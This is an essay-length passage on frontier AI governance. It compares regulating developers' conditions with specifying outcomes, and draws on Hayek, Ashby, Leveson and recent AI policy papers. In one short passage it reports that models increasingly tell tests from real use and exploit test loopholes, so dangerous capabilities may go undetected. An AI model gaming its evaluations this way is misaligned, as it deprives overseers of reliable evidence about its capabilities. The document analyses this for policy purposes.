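# Governing AI development through conditions or through specified outcomes

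## Conditions, outcomes and the safety properties at stake

Governments regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to keep it from causing serious harm. They can do this in two ways. A government can set the conditions under which companies develop AI, such as how many advanced chips they can get, what they must disclose, who pays when something goes wrong, and which risk procedures they must follow. Or it can specify a result that developers must achieve or avoid, for example that no model helps a terrorist build a biological weapon, and leave them to work out how.

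Actual laws mix conditions with specified outcomes, and public debate rarely separates them. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Curl and Rozenshtein note that the media call all of them "AI legislation", whether they concern deepfakes, biased decision-making software or rogue AI systems.

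### The basic terms

A general-purpose AI system can write code, summarise a contract and answer questions about virology, whereas a narrow one only plays chess or only ranks search results. Frontier AI means general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence, so which systems qualify changes every few months. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also distinguish a model, the trained program, from a system, which is one or more models plus whatever the company adds around them, such as a chat window or a content filter. The distinction matters for law because a model that would explain how to make a toxin may sit inside a system that blocks the explanation. The same product could then violate a rule about models but comply with a rule about systems.

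Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numerical values inside it, on the basis of examples, and every adjustment requires operations. Regulators like the figure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because reaching a very large figure requires a great many expensive chips. It is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

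An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. These can differ, since a model may be able to explain how to culture a pathogen but refuse nearly every time someone asks. For bioweapons, the most relevant design is the uplift study. Researchers give one group of people access to the model and another group only a baseline, such as the internet without AI, then compare how they do on the same task. Evaluations in general have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

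A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which risks it tracks and what it will do about them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most of these practices remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

### Safety of the model, of the developer and of the world

People use "safe AI" to mean at least three different things. A safety property is a feature that keeps serious harm unlikely, and it can belong to a model (it does not help anyone build a bioweapon), to a developer (it notices and corrects faults in its models) or to the world (no catastrophe follows).

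None of these guarantees another. A developer with excellent procedures can train a dangerous model, discover the danger and lock the model away, while a careless developer can produce a harmless model by luck. Even if every model on the market passes its evaluation, a catastrophe can come from a model that nobody evaluated or one that somebody altered after the evaluation. Good enough defences can also keep the world safe even if a model is dangerous. Curl and Rozenshtein mention better ventilation of buildings and faster vaccine development as answers to AI-assisted biological attack, and neither requires changing a model.

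A model's safety is hard to define apart from its use. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that the harms of a tool with many functions do not necessarily inhere in the tool, so a regulator cannot always find them by inspecting it. The same kitchen knife can dice a tomato, open a parcel or fend off a burglar. Their AI example is a language model that relays a restaurant's orders to the kitchen. This use seems benign, but the same model becomes a hazard once the restaurant lets it answer customers' questions about life-threatening allergens.

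The strength of this objection depends on the harm. A bioweapon is bad in anyone's hands, so the difficulty here is mainly that the same knowledge also has good uses. Curl and Rozenshtein note that a model's ability to discuss virology in detail could speed up the development of a vaccine or a weapon, depending on who is asking and why. So even "does not help build a bioweapon" describes a relation between a model and its users, and a law that requires it has to state which users.

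The distinction also shows which assumptions a law relies on. A duty to run a risk-management programme regulates the developer. The legislature hopes that a well-run developer will make safe models and that safe models will keep the world safe, but both are empirical claims that might be false. Requiring a safe world directly is also a problem, because no company controls the world. A developer can answer for what its own models do, but hardly for what a rival's models do.

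### What makes a rule a condition or an outcome

A condition is a feature of developers' working environment (their resources, information, incentives or procedures) that a rule sets without dictating the results. A specified outcome is a result that a rule identifies in advance and either requires or forbids.

A rule sets a condition rather than an outcome if a developer can comply with it perfectly and the result is still in doubt. A company can file every report on time, hold the required insurance, carry out its annual risk review, and still release a model that does something terrible. It has broken none of those rules because they all set conditions. If the law had required that the model not do the terrible thing, the release itself would have been the breach. An inspector checking a condition looks for chips, filings, policies and minutes of meetings, while one checking an outcome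 needs evidence about the model or what happened to people because of it.

A specified outcome can be a level of risk or performance as well as an event, so the law can sometimes act on it before anyone is harmed. For example, building codes sometimes require that everyone can get out of a building within a set time, and a building can fail that requirement even if it never catches fire.

An outcome rule does not necessarily leave developers free to choose their methods. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, points out that when there is currently only one way to achieve a required outcome, a rule requiring the outcome offers no more flexibility than a rule requiring the method. If removing certain papers from the training data were the only reliable way to stop a model from helping with pathogens, a law requiring that outcome would in effect require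 developers to remove those papers.

### The four rule types

The vocabulary for regulating through conditions or outcomes comes mostly from older industries. In 2018, at the request of the federal pipeline safety agency, a committee of the United States National Academies reported on safety regulation for pipelines, offshore drilling and similar industries. The report dealt with very rare accidents that do enormous damage, so its scheme for classifying rules suits frontier AI well. The committee found the existing labels nearly useless. For example, "performance-based" traditionally described a rule that sets a result and lets firms choose how to reach it, but some regulators used the term for rules that set no result.

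The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* replaces the labels with two questions. The first is whether a rule commands a means (take or avoid this action) or an end (achieve or avoid this result). The second is whether it targets one contributor to the problem, which makes it "micro", or the ultimate problem itself, which makes it "macro". American car regulation includes both micro and macro rules. Separate federal standards cover a car's lights, brakes and stability, and each deals with one factor in crashes. For fuel economy, the regulator sets an average for the manufacturer's whole fleet and lets the company choose how to meet it, such as with lighter bodies or smaller engines.

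Crossing the two questions gives four types.

A micro-means rule prescribes an action aimed at one link in the causal chain, such as installing a particular type of valve or building a pipeline from a particular grade of steel. In AI, California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of generative models to enable watermarking, a hidden or visible mark that shows where an image or text came from. Compliance is easy to see, but it doesn't guarantee that fewer people will be fooled by fakes. Most people call this type of rule "prescriptive". Coglianese and Crum say that, for model training, it would mean an official list of permissible algorithms and mathematical functions.

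A micro-ends rule requires a result at one link in the chain. For example, an electrical component must pass a shock test, or a factory must emit no more than a set amount of sulphur dioxide. This is performance-based regulation in the traditional sense. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* says such standards specify outcomes to achieve or avoid and let firms decide how to do so. Part of China's 2024 draft security standard works this way, requiring a generative model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank "correctly".

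A macro-means rule, usually called management-based regulation, requires a firm to manage itself with the ultimate problem in mind. The firm must analyse its threats, write a safety plan, carry it out and revise it periodically, but it chooses its own precautions. The standard AI example is the duty in the European Union's AI Act to implement a risk-management system. In The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, Cary Coglianese and Thomas Menzies stress that these rules do not require a demonstrable reduction in the risk of a major accident. Such a reduction would be very hard to demonstrate anyway, because these accidents are rare and complex.

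A macro-ends rule prohibits the ultimate problem or penalises it when it occurs. Examples include duties to avoid transport accidents, keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, and pay for oil spills. An AI version would make a model's developer strictly liable for whatever an autonomous agent built on that model does, so the developer would pay for any harm the agent caused, whether or not the developer had taken care. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, mentions this as one choice open to governments.

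Her paper also shows why the committee's scheme is useful. She cites the European risk-management duty and the Chinese question bank as examples of "command-and-control" regulation of AI, but they differ on both of the scheme's questions. The European duty covers only how a company runs itself, while the Chinese question bank only sets a pass mark for the model.

Rules about means, whether micro or macro, set conditions, while micro-ends rules mostly specify outcomes. Macro-ends rules include some of each, as the discussion of liability below explains. The committee's classification covers only commands, which it sorts by what the commanded firm has to do, but a government can also change a developer's conditions without commanding the developer. For example, a ban on selling advanced chips abroad is a micro-means rule for the chip maker, but it also leaves foreign developers with fewer chips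 without requiring anything of them.

### Precision and timing are separate questions

Lawyers have long argued about rules versus principles, or roughly whether the law should say "no more than 50 kilometres an hour" or "drive with due care". Conditions and outcomes can each be precise or vague, so an outcome is not necessarily a principle, even though both seem to leave room for judgment. "Report every training run above this many operations" is a precise condition, while "maintain appropriate risk management" is a vague one. Outcomes range from the precise Chinese pass mark to the vague "keep the workplace free from recognised hazards". A legislature that has chosen to specify outcomes must still decide how precise to make them.

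Interventions also differ in timing, whether they set conditions or specify outcomes. Curl and Rozenshtein sort interventions by whether they mainly prevent harm or respond to it. They class licensing, testing before release and restrictions on capabilities as preventive, and incident reporting and content takedown orders as responsive. The table sorts interventions by both this distinction and the one between conditions and outcomes.

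| | Mainly before the harm | Mainly after the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A duty to disclose test results before release | A duty to report incidents |
| Specified outcome | A pass mark that a model must reach before release | A penalty for breaking a general duty to avoid accidents |

When to act is therefore a separate question from whether to govern through conditions or outcomes, although people often use arguments about the first to settle the second. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is worth more when the harm is irreversible or arrives too fast for a remedy. But prevention also requires someone to predict the harm, and it risks restricting too much. Responding afterwards lets society learn, but victims have to bear their losses during slow and uncertain proceedings, whereas developers pay the costs of prevention at first and typically pass them on to customers. These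 considerations strongly favour acting before an engineered pandemic rather than after it, but they leave open whether the government should prescribe procedures or set a limit that the model itself has to meet.

### Hard cases

Liability is hard to classify. Writers on AI policy usually count it among the conditions, as a background incentive set by law. The National Academies count it among rules about ends, alongside general duties, because the legal consequence attaches only to the ultimate harm. They add that the threat of paying damages can produce the same conduct as a direct command. Cleaners put out wet-floor signs to avoid liability, just as they would if a regulation required it.

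Both classifications are defensible because they use different criteria. The committee classifies a rule by what triggers its legal consequence, which under strict liability is a result. A rule is a condition, however, if it leaves the result open. Under strict liability, a developer whose model causes a billion dollars of damage and who pays the billion has done everything the law requires. The law sets a price on the harm and leaves the amount to the developer's own calculation, so strict liability is a condition. Under a general duty to prevent such damage, the same developer would have broken the law even after paying. That duty is therefore a specified outcome, though the committee also puts it under macro-ends. Emissions taxes are conditions too. The committee lists them under micro-ends because the tax falls on an output, but a tax fixes a price and leaves the quantity open.

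The boundary is somewhat blurred. If the payment is so large that no company would choose to cause the harm and pay, liability works much like a prohibition. If the harm exceeds everything the company owns, bankruptcy limits the payment and the price loses much of its effect. When liability depends on negligence, a court also asks whether the developer took reasonable care, so it ends up judging procedures. Curl and Rozenshtein say that tort liability, which lets victims sue for such harm, is both responsive and preventive, so it also blurs the distinction between acting before harm and acting after it.

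A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, determines who must follow some other rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which the Trump administration repealed in January 2025, required developers who trained a model above a threshold to tell the government and disclose, among other things, the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) on biological weapons. The order imposed a condition on information, since it did not prescribe which tests to run or what result was acceptable. The registry of frontier models that Hadfield proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly would have worked similarly, with a threshold just beyond GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose that threshold because the government had no knowledge of models beyond it, and they did not claim that models became dangerous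 at that point.

The same number could serve as a ceiling, so that nobody may train a model with more than that many operations. Such a cap is a condition on resources, because it limits the compute that goes into a model and leaves open what comes out. A developer may stay under the ceiling and still produce a dangerous model, or exceed it and produce a harmless one. The cap could be phrased as an outcome ("no such run takes place"), but so could a rule about any action. Sulphur dioxide limits look similar but do specify an outcome, because the sulphur dioxide itself does the damage.

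An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated capability. Bengio and colleagues use the term more widely, to include regulations that work this way. Such a commitment combines both types of rule. The "if" half is a result, a fact about what the model can do, and someone has to run evaluations to detect it. The "then" half is usually a measure, such as tighter security for the weights. The commitment doesn't forbid the capability itself, so it leaves results open, as a condition does. But it still depends on measuring them, as an outcome rule does, because the precaution never starts if the evaluation misses the capability.

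Which models get safeguards depends heavily on whether the burden of proof is to show safety or to show danger. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A rule that required safeguards only after proof of danger would not have required them for any of those models.

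In the National Academies' scheme, disclosure is micro-means when it aims to inform consumers and macro-means when it aims to make the firm face its own contribution to the problem. Either way, it is a condition. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The committee classes safety-case regulation as macro-means, which fits a rule that only requires the developer to write the document. But if the developer may not release the model until a regulator accepts the argument, the law also specifies an outcome, "safe enough", and leaves the regulator to decide what that means. Whether licences and other forms of prior approval also specify an outcome depends on the grounds for refusing them.

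| Instrument | What the rule fixes | Rule type | Condition or specified outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales | Resources | Micro-means, for the seller | Condition |
| Compute threshold that triggers duties | Who falls under other rules | None by itself | Follows the duties it triggers |
| Cap on training compute | Resources | Micro-means | Condition |
| Disclosure and registration | Information | Micro-means or macro-means, by purpose | Condition |
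| Strict liability | Incentives | Macro-ends | Condition |
| Compulsory insurance | Incentives and ability to pay | Micro-means | Condition |
| Duty to manage risk | Procedures | Macro-means | Condition |
| If-then commitment | A precaution, once a capability appears | Usually means, with a result as the trigger | Both |
| Safety case or licence before release | A procedure and the standard for approval | Macro-means, plus an end if approval depends on safety | Both |
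| Risk or capability limit for a model | A result | Micro-ends | Specified outcome |
| General duty to avoid catastrophe | A result | Macro-ends | Specified outcome |
| Regulatory market | Results, which licensed private bodies turn into requirements | Ends for the private bodies, anything for developers | Specified outcome at the top, often conditions below |

### The biorisk outcome

Hadfield gives an unusually clear example of a specified outcome for frontier AI. No model may give a non-state actor a better chance of making a bioweapon than that actor would have with the non-AI tools and methods that already exist. (She would have licensed private bodies, and not the developers, translate this into technical requirements.) Write *p*₀ for the chance that such an actor, say a terrorist group, succeeds with existing non-AI tools, and *p*₁ for the chance when the group has the model as well.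 The required outcome is

*p*₁ ≤ *p*₀.

The inequality doesn't specify how a developer must meet it. A developer could filter the training data, train the model to refuse, screen its customers, or keep the model in-house. It is not entirely clear that all of these count, because screening customers changes what a terrorist can get from the company's system but doesn't change the model itself. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer can rely only on changes to the model, and users may be able to undo some of those.

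The baseline is the most important choice in the sentence. Hadfield's comparison leaves AI out, while Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk that a release adds to what existing models or other technologies already pose. As an invented example, suppose *p*₀ is 1 in 1,000, a model already on the market raises the chance to 3 in 1,000, and another company's new model gives the same help. The new model's marginal risk is zero, so a rule based on marginal risk would allow it. Under the non-AI baseline it fails, because the chance is 2 in 1,000 higher than *p*₀. A marginal-risk rule loosens every time somebody releases a more dangerous model, and a rule with a non-AI baseline does not. The drawback of the non-AI baseline is that the second company may have to withhold its model even though doing so makes nobody safer as long as the first model stays available.

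Read literally, the standard also allows no increase at all, and a model that merely helps people read scientific papers faster might cause a small one. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which Hadfield wrote with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has the looser objective of "high confidence" that frontier models do not "significantly" increase bioterror threats from non-state actors. In symbols, *p*₁ − *p*₀ must stay below some margin *ε*, and someone must be highly confident that it does. Both the margin and the confidence level are judgments about acceptable risk. Hadfield complains that AI companies and industry-led standards bodies now make such judgments with little input from governments.

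In the committee's terms, the biorisk outcome is a micro-ends rule. The ultimate problem is deaths from a deliberate epidemic, and a model's contribution to one kind of attacker's chances is only one step in the causal chain leading to them. A developer can breach the rule years before any attack, or without one ever happening. A deliberate epidemic can still happen if every developer complies, because *p*₀ is not zero and the rule does not cover state weapons programmes.

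## The argument from complexity for setting conditions

The best-known argument for setting conditions rather than specifying outcomes began as an argument about economies. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised governments that tried to secure full employment by managing total spending. He thought unemployment came mainly from a mismatch between what people wanted to buy and where people worked. Curing it would take changes in many prices and wages, and nobody could calculate which ones or by how much. Economists had concentrated on total spending, he argued, because they could measure it. The extra money drew workers into jobs that would last only as long as inflation continued, so the policy would lead to unemployment later.

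Hayek's diagnosis of unemployment is open to dispute, but his argument about knowledge can survive without it. It has three premises:

1. Results in a complex system depend on more particular facts than any authority can gather.
2. An authority that lacks those facts and still tries to choose the results will do harm.
3. An authority can nevertheless know, in general terms, which conditions lead to which kinds of result.

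If all three hold, the authority should set the conditions and let the results form by themselves.

### What an authority can know

Averages are enough to predict some systems. An insurer can forecast next year's car crashes fairly well without knowing anything about individual drivers. The price of copper is different because it depends on how particular mines, factories and buyers are connected, and the people involved each know something the others don't. Hayek thought that no single mind could collect all these facts. He saw calculation as a lesser problem, since he expected that computers could easily produce the answer if somebody supplied the facts.

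The second premise involves two kinds of harm. An authority may get things wrong, as Hayek thought governments had with employment. It also gains new power over people, and using that power disrupts the market and other processes that draw on scattered knowledge.

The third premise rests on what Hayek called pattern prediction. Someone who knows the rules of various ball games can soon tell which one is being played and what kinds of moves to expect. Predicting the score would require knowing the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment. Similarly, an economist can say that competition will bring supply and demand into balance but not at what price. Hayek had developed this idea in *The theory of complex phenomena* (1964). Pattern predictions can turn out false, so they are still scientific. They are also useful in practice because, as Hayek says in a passage quoted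 in Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science*, someone who knows which conditions produce a pattern can create those conditions and see whether the pattern appears.

Hayek ended his Nobel lecture by contrasting a craftsman, who shapes an object into the form he wants, with a gardener, who provides a suitable environment and lets the plants grow. A gardener knows that tomatoes need sun and water but doesn't decide where each leaf will go. Hayek wanted governments to treat society the way a gardener treats plants.

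Pattern predictions are also possible in machine learning. As Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) explain in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, a model's training loss, which measures its prediction errors, falls along a fairly regular curve as developers add data, compute and model size. It is much harder to predict which tasks the finished model will be able to do. GPT-3, released in 2020, resembled earlier models except in size, yet it could learn a new task from a few examples. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2% of them, but OpenAI's o3 soon solved over 25%. A regulator in 2020 could have known that bigger models would make fewer prediction errors without knowing what to forbid them from doing.

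### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Hayek's argument is about what an authority can know. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and organisms), proved a related limit on what a regulator can do. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes a game played on a table, where each row is a disturbance and each column is a response. The regulator sees which disturbance has occurred and chooses a response, and the cell where the two meet is the result. Suppose there are six disturbances and two responses.

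| Disturbance | Response α | Response β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d |
| 2 | d | a |
| 3 | b | e |
| 4 | e | b |
| 5 | c | f |
| 6 | f | c |

No result appears twice in the same column, so each result appears at most twice in the whole table. The regulator gets one cell from each of the six rows, so at least three different results must occur. It can reach this minimum by alternating α and β, which gives a, a, b, b, c and c. In general, with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, at least *r*/*c* distinct results remain. This is the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities.

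In a hypothetical case, the disturbances could be six ways a new model might cause trouble, and an agency's only responses could be to approve the model or ban it. With so few responses, the agency can't steer every case to the same result. Ashby adds that a regulator can't control more than its channels of information allow. If its capacity is fixed, reorganising it internally won't remove the limit, so it has to choose what to control. For instance, an economist has to choose which aspects of the economy to work on, and a psychotherapist has to choose which symptoms to neglect.

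Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology" and objects to treating it as a general truth about control. Ashby would have conceded part of this, since he says the law is a theorem about tables and owes nothing to experiment. Its relevance depends on whether real cases meet its assumption that one response never produces the same result against two different disturbances, and often they don't. A tortoise's shell, one of Ashby's own examples, protects it from bites, blows and falling stones alike. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment by making its random movements faster or slower. Ashby has a version of the theorem for such cases, in which each result can appear *k* times in a column and the minimum falls to *r*/(*kc*). In the example above, *k* = 3 would allow a single result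 for all six disturbances. Locking a model's weights in a secure building works somewhat like the shell, because it stops thieves with very different plans.

Ashby's law supports delegating the choice of method, which both conditions and specified outcomes can allow. A condition that never changes is a single response, and under Ashby's original assumption a single response leaves as many results as there are disturbances. Conditions do better when they prompt other people to respond. Strict liability, for example, gives thousands of engineers a reason to look for fixes that no agency would have thought of. A specified outcome also does this if it leaves the method open. The law counts most heavily against detailed lists of required actions, which are also conditions.

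### A few firms instead of a market

Hayek's first premise fits a market better than it fits frontier AI development. He held that competition produces its characteristic results only among a fairly large number of people, whereas only a few companies develop frontier AI. Managers at each company plan which models to train, how much compute each one gets and when to release it. A government can demand those plans and send inspectors, but it could never collect all the private facts that affect the price of copper that way.

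A defender of Hayek could answer that many of the relevant facts lie outside the companies, with users, attackers and the businesses that connect models to their own tools. Developers also don't fully understand their own models. Kolt and colleagues write that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do.

This answer saves the first premise but weakens the case for leaving results to the system. In Hayek's market, somebody knows each relevant fact, and prices allow everyone's decisions to reflect those facts. If nobody has discovered that a model can help design a pathogen, prices cannot reflect that danger. Competition may encourage people to look for such facts, but it also pushes developers to release quickly, which leaves less time to look.

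### Forbidding a result takes less knowledge

The second premise is most plausible when an authority tries to choose a particular result, such as a wage or level of employment, but a safety regulator usually wants to prevent a result. In the table above, the regulator can't guarantee result a, because a is impossible after four of the six disturbances. But it can always avoid result f by answering disturbance 6 with β and any other disturbance with α, so it doesn't need to tell the other five apart.

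Hadfield's biorisk outcome has this form, and it doesn't specify what a model is for, who buys it or what it costs. To apply the rule, a regulator has to know something about pathogens and the model, but not what the AI industry should look like in five years.

However, a prohibition covers only the harms that somebody has thought of. Kolt and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk through "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", because complex systems can fail in ways that nobody foresaw. Some conditions also cover unforeseen harms. Strict liability applies even to a harm that no legislator imagined, and a limit on computing power holds back every danger that requires very large training runs. Prohibitions also depend on tests that can miss the forbidden result.

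Companies can also adapt to a prohibition. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that they learn to satisfy the regulator's categories and that harm moves to places where fewer people are watching. He presents this as a general consequence of complexity, and his white paper doesn't measure it in any AI market. The argument also applies to conditions, since a developer can stay just below a compute threshold as easily as it can train a model to pass a particular test. It is therefore a stronger argument against relying on any single rule than against specifying outcomes.

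Hayek's second premise is therefore weak when a regulator specifies only a short list of grave harms that it can define and detect, but it gets stronger as the list grows. A government that specified acceptable results for employment, education, political opinion and scientific progress would need nearly as much knowledge as one planning an economy.

### Uncertainty about the conditions themselves

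The third premise is in tension with the first. If a system is too complex for anyone to predict its results, the effect of changing its conditions may be unpredictable too. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* distinguishes two kinds of ignorance in Hayek's account of complex phenomena. People may lack the data to fill in a theory, or the theory itself may be incomplete, so that even perfect data wouldn't yield a full explanation. A gardener can cope with the first problem, but the second is worse, because a gardener who doesn't understand a plant may harm it, for example by watering a cactus every day.

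Economic theory and a long history of markets supported Hayek's confidence in the third premise. Even so, his former pupil G. L. S. Shackle doubted that markets reliably tend towards order, because people act on expectations that events can repeatedly prove wrong. Econlib replies that the market keeps moving towards equilibrium even if it never arrives, and that government intervention has in practice been the most destabilising influence. Both claims depend on experience with markets, and frontier AI has no comparable record to show that a given mix of liability, disclosure and chip controls tends to produce safe models.

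Side effects can also outweigh the intended effect. In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), Paz describes firms that split up their systems to avoid regulatory thresholds. His data are about dropout among engineering students, which he attributes partly to long chains of compulsory courses that turn small setbacks into large ones. The analogy makes his claim about AI plausible but can't show how often firms avoid thresholds this way or how much harm it does.

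The best reply for Hayek's side is that some conditions affect results directly enough for the effect to be predictable. A developer without chips can't do a very large training run, whatever else is uncertain. Governments can also change a condition a little, observe what happens and change it back. Hayek recommended improving parts of a system by experiment without waiting to understand the whole. How much harm an error does depends on what the regulator has fixed, and the economist Martin Weitzman modelled this for the choice between fixing prices and fixing quantities.

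This reply favours small interventions, whether they set conditions or specify outcomes. According to *F.A. Hayek, Complexity Pioneer*, Hayek objected to interventions that try to transform a society as a whole. By that reasoning, he should worry more about a worldwide cap on training compute than about a ban on helping terrorists make bioweapons. The cap sets a condition but would reorganise an entire industry, while the ban specifies an outcome and would leave most of the industry as it was.

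### When there is no second attempt

Gardeners learn from plants that die, but a government can't learn in the same way from an engineered pandemic that kills a large part of the population. Ashby noticed that the standard for good regulation changes in such cases. A person with three lottery tickets does well if one of them wins, whereas an organism facing disturbances that could each kill it does well only if it survives all of them.

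Ashby also describes how a regulator can respond either to an error or to signs that one is coming. A gas-heated incubator contains a capsule that swells as the temperature rises and reduces the flame. This requires very little knowledge, because the capsule responds to the error whatever its cause. But the temperature has to drift before the capsule reacts, and the eggs have to survive the drift. Shivering can start after the body has cooled, or earlier, at the sight of something that will bring cold. Only the earlier kind of reaction helps against a catastrophe, and it requires knowing which signs come before the harm.

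Conditions can be defended fairly well against this objection. A government can set many of them in advance, and some reduce the damage from a catastrophe that nobody has specifically predicted. Keeping AI systems out of a power grid's controls, for example, protects the grid against a confused model, a malicious one and a hacked one. Smaller incidents may also repeat even if the catastrophe happens only once, and regulators can adjust conditions in response to those. The objection does show that a government can't always wait to see what develops before it acts. The same is true when a government specifies outcomes, because a penalty for causing a catastrophe does little good if nobody acts until the catastrophe has happened.

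### From complexity to early intervention

Kolt and colleagues start from much the same description of complex systems as Hayek and conclude that governments need to be able to intervene early. They find several properties of complex systems in AI. One is rapid growth, as the compute used to train models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2010 and 2024. Another is emergence, where a whole has properties that are hard to infer from its parts, as when a larger model suddenly gains a new ability.

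AI systems can also create feedback loops. An algorithm that predicts house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those prices become the data for its next predictions. Text written by AI models ends up in the training data of later models, where errors and biases may compound. Kolt and colleagues say that training on large amounts of AI-generated data can degrade models in some circumstances, though they note that such data were central to building the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They also expect new loops as companies use AI models to test the safety of other AI models.

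Cascades occur when a failure in one place causes failures elsewhere. A power cut can take down the internet, which can cause more power cuts. Since many products run on the same few foundation models, one minor defect can appear in all of them at once. Kolt and colleagues imagine an AI system that controls the water supply cooling the data centres on which AI systems run, so that a single fault could spread in both directions. More isolated systems probably pose less severe risks.

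They reach a different conclusion from Hayek mainly because they have a different kind of feedback in mind. In his market, a shortage raises the price, the higher price attracts supply, and the shortage shrinks. In their examples, the first failure makes the next one more likely. A gardener's restraint is good policy when a system tends to correct its own errors but bad policy when it amplifies them. A complex system can do either, so someone has to find out which applies to each risk.

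The first recommendation is that policymakers be able to act early and at scale. Closing a border works best before a disease has spread, even though that is when officials know least about it. The case for strong action can therefore weaken as evidence accumulates, because by then the action no longer works. Acting at scale may require automated tests and oversight, despite their faults, since people can't manually check a tool that operates in thousands of places.

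The second is adaptive governance, meaning institutions that revise their rules as they learn. Kolt and colleagues compare frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union and find that all have some way to change, but none specifies what information should trigger a change. They consider this only partly a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency will fail in a complex system. Hayek shared that view of rules, but he would have distrusted their alternative of giving regulators discretion.

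Their third recommendation concerns how much risk, and how much evidence of it, should prompt a government to act. Regulators often wait until the evidence meets some standard of proof, by which time intervention may cost more or achieve less. Kolt and colleagues propose "satisficing", which here means making decisions with information that is incomplete but good enough. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard when interim red-teaming finds dangerous capabilities, without waiting for the final results or a study estimating the exact probability of harm.

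Kolt and colleagues also use a limited version of the precautionary principle, the legal doctrine that supports acting on a risk before anyone has conclusively established it. Critics say that the principle fails a cost-benefit test because it gives up the gains from new technology. Kolt and colleagues reply that the result depends on how the harm from delay and the burden of precautions grow. If a risk spreads quickly through connected systems, the harm from delay multiplies, while the burden of early precautions often grows only additively.

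Suppose a suspected fault, if real, has done $1 million of damage, and the total doubles every month until someone stops it. A precaution would prevent further damage at a cost of $20 million a month, and a study to establish whether the fault is real takes ten months. Taking the precaution during the study would cost $200 million, while waiting would lead to about $1 billion of damage if the fault is real, so the precaution is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real is above roughly 20%. If the study took four months, the precaution would cost $80 million and the damage would reach only $16 million, so it would be better to wait even if the fault were certain to be real.

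The weakest step is the assumption that precautions have additive costs. If a delayed model would have sped up medical research, which would in turn have sped up further research, the loss from the delay multiplies too. The losses from precaution then grow along with the harms it prevents, so complexity no longer automatically favors precaution. Kolt and colleagues claim only that early costs are "often" additive, and they leave the thresholds for particular settings to future work. They also do not choose between conditions and outcomes. In their red-teaming example, a finding about what a model can do leads to a change in the standards developers must meet, much like an if-then commitment.

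### Safety as a constraint

Engineers already manage properties that emerge from complex systems. Nancy Leveson, who works on the safety of aircraft and spacecraft at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as such a property. "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," she told the trade magazine Control. Components that each work as designed can still cause a disaster in combination, so making each one more reliable won't necessarily make the whole system safe.

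Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* therefore proposes a model of accidents that covers organisations as well as machines. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes her view that accidents result from inadequate control or enforcement of safety constraints at each level of a system's development and operation. A constraint is a limit on behaviour, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Air traffic controllers can maintain that distance without predicting every aircraft's position days in advance.

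Her book *Engineering a Safer World* places the constraints within a hierarchy of controllers, each with a "process model", or picture of what it controls. For frontier AI, the hierarchy might run from a legislature through an agency and a company's management to the engineers and the model. Each level would impose limits on the one below and need information back from it. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, this can break down when feedback goes missing or people ignore it, when a controller's process model becomes inaccurate, or when the constraints erode under pressure.

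The constraint at the top is a specified outcome, but much of what keeps it in force consists of conditions, such as duties to report incidents and procedures for acting on them. This corrects Hayek's contrast, since a gardener who fences a pond so that no child drowns has specified one outcome and still lets the garden grow. Leveson's account also gives a reason to doubt a rule that only requires testing models one at a time, because several models that each pass could still cause an accident together.

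Her approach transfers imperfectly to frontier AI. An aircraft has a manufacturer, an operator and a regulator who can ground it, while developers of frontier models work in several countries under no common authority. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also run it outside the hierarchy. Engineers can usually say which physical states of an aircraft are dangerous, but nobody can yet list all the dangerous things a general-purpose model might do. There is no constraint to enforce for dangers missing from the list, so a government has to rely on conditions that work without one, such as isolating critical infrastructure or limiting how quickly developers can scale up.

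## Prices, targets and pace in regulating innovation

A government that wants cleaner air can tax each tonne of pollution, which sets a condition, or limit how much a factory may emit, which specifies an outcome. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the standard formal comparison of the two, treats the choice as a problem of uncertainty.

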